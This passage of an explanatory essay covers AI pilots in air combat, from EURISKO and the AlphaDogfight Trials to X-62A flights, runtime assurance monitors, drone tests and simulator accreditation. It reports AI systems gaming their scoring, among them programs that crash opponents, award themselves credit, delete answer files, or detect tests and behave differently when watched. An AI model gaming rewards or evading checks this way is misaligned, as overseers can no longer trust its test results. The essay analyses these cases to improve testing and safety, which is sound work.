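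The organisers knew that the rules had gaps. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes for the next season, Housman (1982) complains that missiles weighed nothing and that launchers never ran out of them. Some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. Housman proposes limiting ammunition and adding a dice roll that would always hit a small fighter. The draft does not mention EURISKO, but a slow fleet built to outlast its enemies has an obvious advantage when missiles never run out.

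The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. The most repeated detail of that win is that the fleet sank its own damaged ships. *How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009) quotes Lenat as saying that this raised the fleet's agility, because a crippled ship lowered the figure for the whole fleet. Gladwell's article is a doubtful source on its own, because it appeared 27 years after the event and describes the 1981 ships as defenceless, whereas Johnson describes heavy armour. Johnson does not mention the scuttling.

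Lenat had also described the tactic in one of his early papers on the program, so the story does not rest only on his later recollection, though both versions come from him. In that paper, a damaged ship fires on itself and sinks to avoid reducing the fleet's agility, and Lenat says that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. The draft rules also make the story plausible. They allow a player to abandon a damaged ship, and a comment in the draft proposes excluding ships outside the fighting lines from the agility calculation. Under that wording, getting rid of a damaged ship would help the rest of the fleet.

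EURISKO's tactic was legitimate in the tournament because it broke no rules. It would become simulator exploitation if a navy used the game to plan a real fleet, because real ships have crews aboard. Lenat told Gladwell that the other players had filled gaps in the rules with realistic answers, while EURISKO had no such preconceptions. Experienced officers can likewise play a simulation for years without noticing that a rule is missing, because they supply it themselves.

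The scoring software can also have flaws. EURISKO rated its own rules of thumb, and one of them earned a high rating by finding the most valuable concepts and listing itself as their creator. In another story that Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave it and its competitors perfect scores.

### Perfect knowledge of the opponent

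The AlphaDogfight simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position and speed, as well as the opponent's orientation and rate of rotation. Pope and colleagues note that the simulator modelled no sensor noise.

Exact information was especially valuable because the gun's narrow cone allowed an aiming error of only 35 feet at a distance of 2,000 feet. If a sensor placed the opponent 50 feet to one side of its true position, an agent that aimed perfectly at the reported position would do no damage. Knowing the opponent's exact bank angle also helps, because an aircraft usually rolls before it turns and the agent can start to follow the turn before the flight path has changed much.

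The day after the final, The Next Web reported that Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager, had said the AI might also have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, and that there had been some peculiar behaviour in the fights. He also called modelling and simulation "doomed to succeed". The phrase fits any project that trains and tests an agent in the same simulator, because an agent that learns to exploit a wrong assumption in training can exploit it again in testing.

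Javorsek did not claim to have found an artifact, and no published analysis of the trials identifies one. The damage formula and the perfect information explain much of the winning agent's success without a hidden bug. The organisers could have measured the effect of the perfect information by repeating the fights against the human pilot with realistic errors added to the agent's data.

Seven months later, Javorsek sounded more confident. In the slides for his talk to a defence industry conference (Javorsek, 2021, in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*), he called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. He also listed validation and verification among the challenges. While that challenge remains, a 5–0 win with perfect information is too little evidence for his claim about pilots.

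### A difference of one in a million

Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin found that the outcome of a fight could depend on which graphics processor ran the agent's neural network. When they gave identical networks identical inputs on different processors, the outputs differed by about 0.000001. They suspect that the processors round numbers differently, but they did not confirm it. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit.

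The agent sent 50 sets of commands a second, and each small difference changed the situation in which it chose the next set. If a difference doubled every second, it would be about a million times larger after 20 seconds. The differences grew enough to reverse the outcome of some fights, from win to loss or from loss to win. Pope and colleagues do not say whether the overall win rate changed, so the finding is mainly a reason not to read much into a single fight or a short match.

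To fix this, Pope and colleagues trained the policies with observations truncated to six decimal places and commands truncated to two, so that commands of 0.417213 and 0.417214 both became 0.41. Truncation fails when two values lie on either side of a boundary. Commands of 0.4199996 and 0.4200006 become 0.41 and 0.42, which makes the difference between them 10,000 times larger. If commands were spread evenly, a difference of 0.000001 would straddle a boundary once in 10,000 commands, or about once every 50 seconds with four commands sent 50 times a second. Truncation would therefore replace a constant drift with occasional jumps, and they do not report how many jumps remained.

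A tactic that produces the same result on two computers may still be unreliable in a real aircraft, because gusts and sensor errors are far larger than a millionth and rounding does not remove them.

### The right tactics with the wrong controls

A policy can also fail because the vehicle it later controls moves differently from the simulated one. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) reports a test of this in simulated missile combat beyond visual range. The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and when to fire. A separate controller, tuned for each type of aircraft, turns those choices into movements of the throttle and control surfaces.

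A policy trained only on the F-16 flew five types of aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent, with 960 fights for each type. On the four unfamiliar aircraft, it won an average of 45.50 per cent of its fights when each aircraft had its own controller, but only 13.21 per cent when all of them used the F-16's controller settings.

| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller | Wins with the F-16's controller |
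|---|---|---|
| F-15 | 47.40% | 24.90% |
| F/A-18 | 22.00% | 1.88% |
| F-22 | 80.11% | 0.00% |
| F-4N | 32.47% | 26.04% |

The tactics were the same with either controller, but in the F-22, a policy that won four fights in five with the right controller won none of 960 with the wrong one. Training on all five aircraft did not solve the problem. With the F-16's settings, a policy trained this way won 0.34 per cent of its fights in the F-22 and 0.78 per cent in the F/A-18.

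This is an example of the broader sim-to-real gap, or more exactly of a gap between two simulated aircraft, since nothing here exploited an error. Sun and Tan had only the overall percentages from an older experiment, without records of individual fights, and they did not compare repeated training runs. Their radar and missile models are simplified, and their simulation only partly covers weather, electronic warfare and terrain that blocks radar. The test shows how badly a mismatch in control can hurt a good policy, but it cannot predict the size of the loss in a real aircraft.

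### Randomising the simulator

*Domain randomisation* means changing the simulator's settings during training so that a policy cannot rely on any one version. At the start of each fight, the program might draw a new aircraft weight, drag, engine response or control delay. The agent then learns the policy with the best average result:

π* = arg max E[ R(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ stands for the settings drawn for one fight, R(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π earns under those settings, and E is the average over all draws.

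Training across randomised versions of a simulator can remove an exploit if few enough versions contain the fault. Suppose an honest manoeuvre earns 7 points in every version, while an exploit earns 10 where the fault exists and 0 where it doesn't. The exploit earns more on average if more than 70 per cent of versions contain the fault. Randomising an aircraft's maximum turning rate could therefore discourage impossible turns. Randomisation would not have removed Feldt's overflow if every version had stored the force in the same way.

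An agent that can tell the versions apart may also use the exploit only where it works. Charles Ofria, whose work also appears in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, saw similar behaviour in a population of self-copying programs. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop copying there. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so many of them passed. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment instead of in a separate test.

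Training a policy on many aircraft can make it perform worse in any one of them. Sun and Tan's results are limited but encouraging. With the proper controllers, training on five aircraft instead of one raised the win rate in the F-16 from 52.81 to 65.85 per cent and lowered it only slightly in the F-22, from 80.11 to 77.08 per cent.

Lockheed Martin's team did little of this for the trials. It randomly varied some starting positions from the sixth version of its agent onward, so that the agent would not memorise them. Pope and colleagues list domain randomisation and imperfect information as future work.

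The method's main weakness is that it covers only what someone thought to vary. In another experiment from the collection, researchers wanted simulated animals to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomised which objects were edible, but always alternated food and poison. The best networks ignored the objects themselves and treated each as the opposite of the last. Randomising the order fixed this easily, but the researchers saw the need for it only after the networks had exploited the pattern.

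### Noise, opponents and a second simulator

Adding errors to an agent's sensor data discourages tactics that need perfect information, provided the errors resemble real ones. If the simulator uses the simplest kind, a fresh random error in each reading, a policy that can use past readings may learn to average the errors out. At 50 independent readings a second, averaging for one second reduces a typical error from 50 feet to about 7. But if a radar is misaligned, every reading is wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the error. Designers therefore have to include lasting errors, delays, lost tracks and false targets as well as random noise.

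Varying the opponents stops an agent from depending on one adversary's habits. Pope and colleagues trained their agent against thirty opponents as well as copies of itself. They gave each opponent at least a 0.2 per cent chance of selection, so training never dropped the easy ones completely. However, all the opponents flew in the same simulator, so a tactic that exploited an error in its physics would have worked against every one.

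Different opponents can also share a flaw. In a university tournament for a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved program won many games by making a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

A second simulator, written by different people, can expose faults that this variety leaves in place. Engineers run the finished policy in both and investigate any large difference in its results. A policy that relies on an overflow or a collision bug in the first should do worse in the second. A lower score does not prove that the policy exploited a fault. The F-22's win rate, for example, fell to zero only because it had the wrong controller. The engineers have to find when the two flights start to differ and work out which simulator is wrong.

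An easier check is to repeat the flight in the original simulator with a shorter time step. Real physics does not depend on the step, so a result that changes with it points to a simulation error. Sims's swimmers, for example, would have gained less false energy and swum more slowly. This check catches errors caused by too long a time step, but not rules missing from the simulator.

Testing a policy in a second simulator is more useful the more independent that simulator is of the first. BVR Sim comes in two versions, one in Python and a faster one in C++, which can give slightly different flight paths. Sun and Tan do not report using one to check policies trained in the other, and both come from the same project. BVR Sim also takes its aircraft models from JSBSim, a free flight-dynamics program that the AlphaDogfight simulator used too. An agent that exploited an error in JSBSim's aerodynamics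 could therefore keep its advantage when moved between BVR Sim and the AlphaDogfight simulator. B-ACE, another air combat simulator that Sun and Tan mention, has its own flight model and would be a better test for such errors. Even then, a policy could keep winning by exploiting an omission that both simulators share.

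## Moving AI pilots from the simulator to real aircraft

Two simulators can share a mistake about how an aircraft flies, which a test in a real aircraft can reveal. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the AlphaDogfight Trials, first put its agents in a real fighter in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft and going straight to a full-size jet, the X-62A.

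### A real aircraft against simulated opponents

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. ACE's agents dogfought simulated AI opponents, and agents from a separate AFRL programme fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range. The weapons were also simulated. Four organisations supplied ACE's agents. They included Shield AI, which had bought the AlphaDogfight winner, Heron Systems, in 2021, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had built the contest's simulator.

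Moving an AI pilot from the simulator to the X-62A is easier than moving it to an ordinary fighter, because engineers can program the X-62A's flight controls to make it handle like other aircraft. In these tests it imitated an F-16. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, who said that agents send it commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model". Some of the sim-to-real gap may therefore have closed because the aircraft behaved like the model, rather than because the policies coped with differences between the two.

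Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said that the team had no major issues but met "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, he said that agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team closed that gap before flying. Human pilots in the same simulator could have pulled just as hard, but their training discourages it. The agents' early wins are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform in a real jet.

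By September 2023 the X-62A had flown 21 times for ACE. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so the flights tested software that was still changing. They show that the team could find and fix problems quickly, but the agents that later faced a human opponent had flown much less than the total suggests.

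### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The Air Force Test Pilot School, which operates the X-62A, started with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to offensive ones. In the final nose-to-nose engagements, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds.

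Even so, 2,000 feet is four times the minimum separation in Air Force training rules, and Heron's agent had passed within 100 feet of its opponents in the simulator. Between the contest and the flights, the developers had discouraged or blocked the near-collisions that had led to wins in the simulator.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Defense Department statement that the team "pioneered new methods to train and test AI agent compliance" with two sets of requirements. The safety requirements covered collisions and the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads at which it can fly safely. The requirements the department called ethical included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. The statement doesn't describe the methods, so it is unclear whether an agent learned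 to keep its distance or other software prevented it from coming closer.

A speaker in DARPA's video about the X-62A flights says that there were no violations of the training rules, and Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* repeats this as never violating human norms for safe flight. The safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. But the X-62A also has automatic "safety trips", code meant to keep it within its flight envelope, prevent collisions with other aircraft and the ground, and stop it from using weapons when it should not. The agents may have followed the rules on their own, or the trips may have stopped them just before they broke the rules. Officials did not say how often the trips intervened. Either way, a few weeks of dogfights could easily miss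 rare failures.

DARPA also withheld the results of the fights as classified. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said that the agents "performed well in general", and Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of the tests' purpose. That is a fair point about a safety test, but an agent can follow every rule by flying so cautiously that it is easy to beat, and outsiders cannot tell how much following the rules reduced these agents' performance.

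The closest thing to a published score is a remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in December 2023. After a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed fighters, he said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear whether he meant the flights or the simulations. He attributed the advantage to speed, saying that a pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI a microsecond. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent issued a command every 20 milliseconds, which is much faster than a pilot but 20,000 times slower than Kendall's figure for the AI.

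The AI agent also had better information than the human pilot. Search writes that the agent on the X-62A received the data it needed directly from the adversary, in fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors could deliver megabits every second for a computer to interpret. Real sensors also make mistakes, which an enemy will not correct by transmitting its position. A radar warning receiver can report a threat that isn't there, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that doesn't stand out against the sky. Without satellite navigation, an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more.

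The Air Force has since begun to remove this advantage. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that the X-62A used data from an infrared sensor to guide itself into intercept positions against a T-38 training jet. Reaching an intercept position is easier than winning a dogfight, but the aircraft can now do more with its own sensors than it did in the 2023 flights.

### A monitor that can overrule the policy

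When the Air Force announced the dogfights in 2024, Valpiani said that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify machine learning agents for flight-critical systems. An engineer cannot read a neural network line by line and confirm that it will never fly the aircraft into the ground. *Runtime assurance* makes this check unnecessary by placing a separate, simpler monitor between the policy and the aircraft.

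Many times a second, the policy outputs a command and the monitor checks whether it would keep the aircraft within a defined safety limit. If so, the command goes through. If not, the monitor switches to a backup controller, which flies a simple recovery such as levelling the wings and climbing. Once the aircraft is clear of the limit by some margin, the monitor returns control to the policy. Without that margin, control might switch back and forth repeatedly at the edge of the limit.

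F-16s already have a system of this kind for human pilots, which takes control when a crash is imminent and the pilot is not reacting. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it has saved lives.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, because a diving jet cannot stop instantly. Control engineers often use a *barrier condition* to decide when. Let h(x) be the safety margin in situation x, so that it is positive inside the limit and zero on it. The condition is

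dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it has to shrink.

Suppose the minimum altitude is 5,000 feet, so that h is the aircraft's altitude minus 5,000, and α is 0.3 per second. At 6,500 feet the aircraft may descend at up to 450 feet per second. At 6,000 feet the limit is 300, at 5,100 feet it is 30, and at 5,000 feet the aircraft may not descend at all. If an agent dives at a steady 300 feet per second, it reaches the limit at 6,000 feet, and the monitor hands control to the backup controller. If the aircraft then descends exactly as fast as the condition allows, its height above the minimum after *t* seconds is 1,000·e^(−0.3t) feet. This is 223 feet after five seconds and never reaches zero.

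This guarantee holds only if the aircraft can meet the condition. At 6,000 feet, it has to slow its descent by 90 feet per second every second, a pull-up of nearly 3 g on top of the 1 g of level flight. A fighter can do that if it is upright. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll over, it loses 600 feet before the pull-up starts and another 500 during it, ending 100 feet below the minimum. The designer can include the height needed for recovery in h, or choose a smaller α. With α at 0.1, the same dive would trigger the backup at 8,000 feet, which leaves plenty of room to recover but also blocks many useful dives.

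The monitor depends on correct measurements. If the altimeter reads 500 feet too high, a monitor set to enforce a 5,000-foot floor will let the aircraft descend to 4,500 feet. Limits can also conflict, for example when climbing away from the ground would take the aircraft towards another one.

Runtime assurance is a good defence against crashes, but it does little to stop an agent from attacking the wrong aircraft. Suppose an agent mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and turns towards it in level flight at 10,000 feet. Its altitude, speed and distance from other aircraft are all acceptable, so h stays positive and the monitor does not intervene before the agent fires. Designers can add a geofence for weapons, because position is easy to measure, but it is much harder to determine whether an aircraft inside the permitted area is hostile. A monitor that relied on the same sensors as the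 policy would probably make the same mistake.

Even for crashes, leaving the monitor on during training can have the side effect of teaching an agent to rely on it. Suppose a steep dive gains the agent 5 points on average, but one dive in ten ends in a crash, which loses 100 points. The dive is then worth 5 − 10 = −5 points, and the agent learns to avoid it. If a monitor prevents 99 per cent of those crashes, the expected loss falls from 10 points to 0.1 and the dive is worth 4.9, so training encourages it.

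This could cause more crashes than before. If an agent trained without the monitor still made the dive in one fight in 1,000, it would crash once in 10,000 fights. An agent that made the dive in every fight because the monitor usually saved it would crash once in 1,000 fights.

A designer can deduct points for each intervention, but in this example the deduction would have to be about 50 points to make the dive unattractive again. Training without the monitor avoids the problem, but the agent then has no experience of situations where the backup hands control back to it. Testers can check for reliance on the monitor by running the finished policy in simulation with the monitor off and counting the crashes. They can also compare how often the monitor intervenes from one version of the policy to the next. Officials have not said whether ACE's agents trained with the safety trips on, which is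 another reason the number of interventions would be useful to know.

### Have Remy and the simulated missile

In 2025, the X-62A's next agents had the narrower task of evading a surface-to-air missile. Students at the Test Pilot School ran the project, called Have Remy, with Lockheed Martin. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed developed dozens of agents and trained them in simple simulations with domain randomisation, a technique its AlphaDogfight team had left for future work. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, hoped that real flight would fall within the range of conditions the agents had practised. The best agents moved to more realistic simulators, where the students sat in a cockpit and watched them fly.

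At least five agents flew the aircraft in about half a dozen flights that autumn. A crew of two took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then responded to a simulated missile. The crew took over once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit, or exceeded a safety limit. An uncrewed aircraft would need software to serve as this backup controller.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" across more than 100 test points, or about 20 per agent if five agents shared them equally. The company does not give a success rate. Participants told Aerospace America that they were not trying to measure one, since some of the missiles were impossible to evade. They wanted to know whether the agents would fly real aircraft as they had flown in simulation, and agreed that the agents had. The project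 also tested software that measures how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance, which could warn of trouble before the aircraft nears a safety limit.

Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but others were not. Wang recalled an "extremely nauseating" flight in which an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

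It is hard to say whether that turn was clever. A missile-evasion score may leave out the crew's comfort, which doesn't matter on an uncrewed aircraft. But Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that Lockheed also sees the software as a possible aid for pilots, who would have to keep fighting after such a turn. The turn could also have worked because of a weakness in the simulated missile. Live flight would not reveal this, because the missile was still simulated. Nobody has reported such a weakness, but the transfer Lockheed describes is in how the aircraft flew, which does not show that a real missile would have missed.

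Lockheed also recreated in simulation how the agents had behaved in flight, corrected the software and updated the aircraft within hours. This speed leaves little time to check whether a correction has introduced a new unwanted tactic.

### Ordinary F-16s and longer ranges

Because all the earlier projects had to share one aircraft, the Air Force and DARPA started the VENOM programme, which fitted ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets an agent fly them. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), pilots began check flights in June 2026 and an agent controlled one of the jets in July. The kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, and the pilot turns the AI on and off with a switch.

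DARPA (2026) presents the flight mainly as progress in test equipment and does not describe what the agent did in the air or how it was trained. Still, these aircraft should provide a better test of transfer than the X-62A, since they are standard fighters rather than jets designed to imitate a model.

DARPA plans to use them in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which moves from dogfights to combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. AFRL's agents had already flown beyond-visual-range fights in December 2022, but one against one and with a simulated adversary. Search writes that AIR will add *partial observability*, where an agent receives only part of the information about its surroundings, and *concept drift*, where patterns that held in training stop holding, as they would if an enemy changed tactics.

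Longer ranges also delay the reward. If a missile takes a minute to reach its target, an agent that discounted rewards as steeply as Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent would learn almost nothing from the hit. Designers will have to discount rewards less steeply, have the agent make decisions less often, or rely on reward shaping despite its risks.

The most important errors will also change. An agent in a dogfight may collide with a visible opponent, but at long range it is more likely to misidentify a radar contact. A monitor that checks altitude and separation cannot correct that mistake. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and AIR's programme manager, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how far combat AI can be trusted.

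### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Two types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, are in testing. Both are much closer to operational use than the X-62A's agents.

In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A drone had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target digital. The launch followed flights with an inert missile attached and tests of the data link between aircraft and weapon. The launch tested whether the drone could carry, command and release a missile, but not whether it could find and identify a real aircraft.

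DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft can carry out the launch sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if a person approves the shot and software performs the steps that follow. How much the person decides then depends on the parameters. Approving one missile against one identified aircraft is a much narrower decision than approving attacks on anything that enters an area in the next ten minutes, and the announcement does not specify which the parameters allow.

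It also does not say whether any of the drone's software was learned. The Aviationist (2026) says the current drones taxi, take off, patrol along pre-set waypoints and land by themselves, and a later generation is expected to perform tasks such as missile evasion. Engineers could write rules for all of the current tasks. Even on the X-62A, not everything was learned, since Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says the company used reinforcement learning "where appropriate".

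| Tests | Learned software | Written rules and simulated parts | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE dogfights, 2023 | Flew the aircraft with stick, rudder and throttle, possibly with some hand-written parts | Safety trips | When to disengage the AI |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Chose and flew the evasive manoeuvres | The missile and its warning | Take-off, choice of agent and scenario, landing |
| VENOM, July 2026 | An AI agent controlled the flight; training method not stated | Kit linking the agent to the flight controls | When to switch the AI on and off |
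| CCA missile launch, July 2026 | None stated | Digital target; launch sequence automated, method not stated | Whether to release the missile |

The aircraft nearest to combat therefore offer the least public evidence about learned behaviour. Their tests have focused on operating the drones. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes several days in Nevada during which crews refuelled, armed and relaunched YFQ-44As, and the drones joined crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in October that the Air Force had controlled a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target,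 this time from an internal weapons bay.

The Air Force scheduled a harder test, an exercise in Florida called Emerald Flag, for December 2026. According to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026), both types of drone would join F-16s, F-22s and F-35s on a mission against airborne threats. It would be the first live demonstration of the drones' complete sequence from finding a threat to attacking it, with human authorisation where required. Two drones of each type flew to Florida for the exercise, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*, which quotes an officer from the drones' experimental unit as saying in September that they had never taken part in a large exercise "for real".

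The Air Force does not appear to have released any results by early December. The most informative results would cover how often the drones misidentified aircraft, how often operators refused proposed attacks, and what the drones did when they lost contact with the operator. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts for both types in June, six months before the exercise, and it wants at least 500 of the drones by 2032.

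## How much simulated testing can prove

Each drone flies only a few missions in a live exercise, so a fault that appears once in 10,000 missions will almost certainly not show up. Most evidence about rare failures therefore has to come from simulation, and officials have to decide when to believe it.

### What makes a simulator acceptable as evidence

US policy requires three checks before simulated results can support a decision, which the Department of Defense defines in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). *Verification* determines whether a simulator matches its developer's description and specifications. *Validation* determines how accurately the simulator represents the real world for a specific intended use. *Accreditation* officially certifies that the simulator is acceptable for that use.

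Suppose a simulator's specification limits an aircraft to turning at 20 degrees per second. If the code allows 25, the simulator has a verification fault. If the code enforces the limit but the real aircraft can manage only 15, the simulator passes verification but has a validation fault. An official might still accredit it for a study of fuel use on patrol, where aircraft seldom turn hard, but should not accredit it for dogfights.

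The simulated enemy needs validation too. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately. It can compare a simulated enemy radar only with what intelligence services know about the real one, so the simulated enemy is often the hardest part of a simulator to check.

The Department of Defense's manual for simulators in operational and live-fire tests adds stricter rules. Testers must decide at the start how much uncertainty they will accept, then compare simulated results with live data from matching conditions. For major programmes, the simulator must be accredited before the runs that count towards the test, unless the Pentagon's test director grants a waiver. Testers may not validate a model with the data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. If engineers used 20 flights to correct the simulated drag, agreement with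 those flights proves little, so testers need new flights to check the correction.

Useful comparisons need more live data than one might expect. Suppose a simulator predicts that 80 per cent of missiles will hit, and 8 out of 10 live shots do. That result matches the prediction, but it is also compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. If the true rate were only 70 per cent, testers would need about 140 live shots to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. According to the manual, testers should do this kind of calculation in advance.

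Where live data are missing, the manual allows weaker substitutes, such as expert review or comparison with a more detailed model. According to the manual, the lack of live data may also rule out accreditation in some conditions.

### The F-35's simulated battlefield

The F-35 fighter programme took eight years to get one government-run simulator through this process. In that simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at a naval air station in Maryland, pilots in simulated cockpits fly against simulated aircraft and air defences. Lockheed Martin supplied the digital model of the F-35, called "F-35 In-A-Box".

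The programme needed the JSE because its test ranges could not reproduce a modern enemy. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* said the ranges did not have enough threats, or complex enough ones, to stress the aircraft fully. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, required 64 simulated trials. These made up 42 per cent of all mission trials, according to DOT&E's report for 2022. The F-35s defended against enemy aircraft in 11 of the simulated trials, defended against cruise missiles in 22, and attacked defended territory in 31.

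A government team took over the simulator work from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. DOT&E wrote in its report for 2021, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, that the team underestimated the effort needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulation, and that the schedule slipped by nearly a year every year. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the programme office found in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and could not be used for further testing until engineers fixed it.

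Officials finally accredited the JSE, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. It still had 65 known deficiencies, some of them in the models of the F-35, the battlefield and the threats. DOT&E examined the measures for dealing with these deficiencies and judged that the testing would be adequate. The crews then finished the trials in only three weeks. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, reports that they flew the last one on 21 September.

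In April 2024 the director, Douglas Schmidt, told Congress that the whole test had been adequate to evaluate the F-35's mission capability. Schmidt (2024) counted 89 missions and 75 weapon events in the open air as well as the 64 simulated missions. He was assessing the quality of the test, and DOT&E keeps the results for the aircraft itself classified. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the test report, but its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says the redactions obscure the overall conclusions. Outsiders therefore know that the test office trusted the simulator, but they don't know how closely its results matched real flights.

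DOT&E was right to insist on accreditation, since an inaccurate simulator could have given false assurance about two-fifths of the missions. But the programme kept building aircraft while it waited. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reports that the simulator's delays held up testing required before full-rate production, though the factory was already making more than 125 aircraft a year. By the end of September 2023, it had produced 628 for the US services. The simulated evidence was ready when the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, but it came too late to influence the purchase of those 628 aircraft.

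Accreditation also has to keep up with changes to the aircraft. The next round of simulated F-35 tests needs a new model of the aircraft's updated software, which is due to be accredited in fiscal year 2027, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. DOT&E also considers it unacceptable that so few later updates to the model are under contract. The engineers on the X-62A reprogrammed their agents almost daily. They could run each new agent in an accredited simulator without modelling it separately, but a retrained agent may start to fly in ways for which nobody has validated the simulator. For example, a simulator with good data on ordinary turns may be wrong about a turn made by banking the opposite way and pushing the nose away.

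The JSE trials also differ from tests of learned software because the F-35's pilots had learned to fly elsewhere and had not made millions of attempts to find out what raised their score in the JSE. A deficiency might help or hurt them by accident. An agent trained there could learn to exploit any of the 65 deficiencies that affected its reward, so a simulator good enough for testing human pilots may not be good enough for testing an agent that trained in it.

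### What a million clean runs show

Weapons that choose their own actions have to meet requirements about what they must never do. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) compares them with rifles. Officials who certify a rifle check that it will not explode in the user's face, but not whether a soldier might fire it at his own side, because the army relies on screening and training to prevent that. An autonomous weapon's designers have to prevent it themselves and show that they have. Tate and Sparrow, who work at a research institute that advises the Pentagon, want evidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure has several zeros after the decimal point.

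This is a stricter standard than armies apply to soldiers, since nobody tries to prove that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. The difference is justified because, although a soldier's misjudgement is usually his own, a hundred drones with the same policy may all make the same mistake in the same situation.

Simulation seems well suited to providing this evidence because it can produce so many runs. Suppose a policy fails with an unknown probability *p* on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest *p* they cannot rule out satisfies

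(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent, and after a million it is at most 3 in a million. Even if the X-62A's 21 flights had all tested the same software without a failure, the limit would still be 13 per cent.

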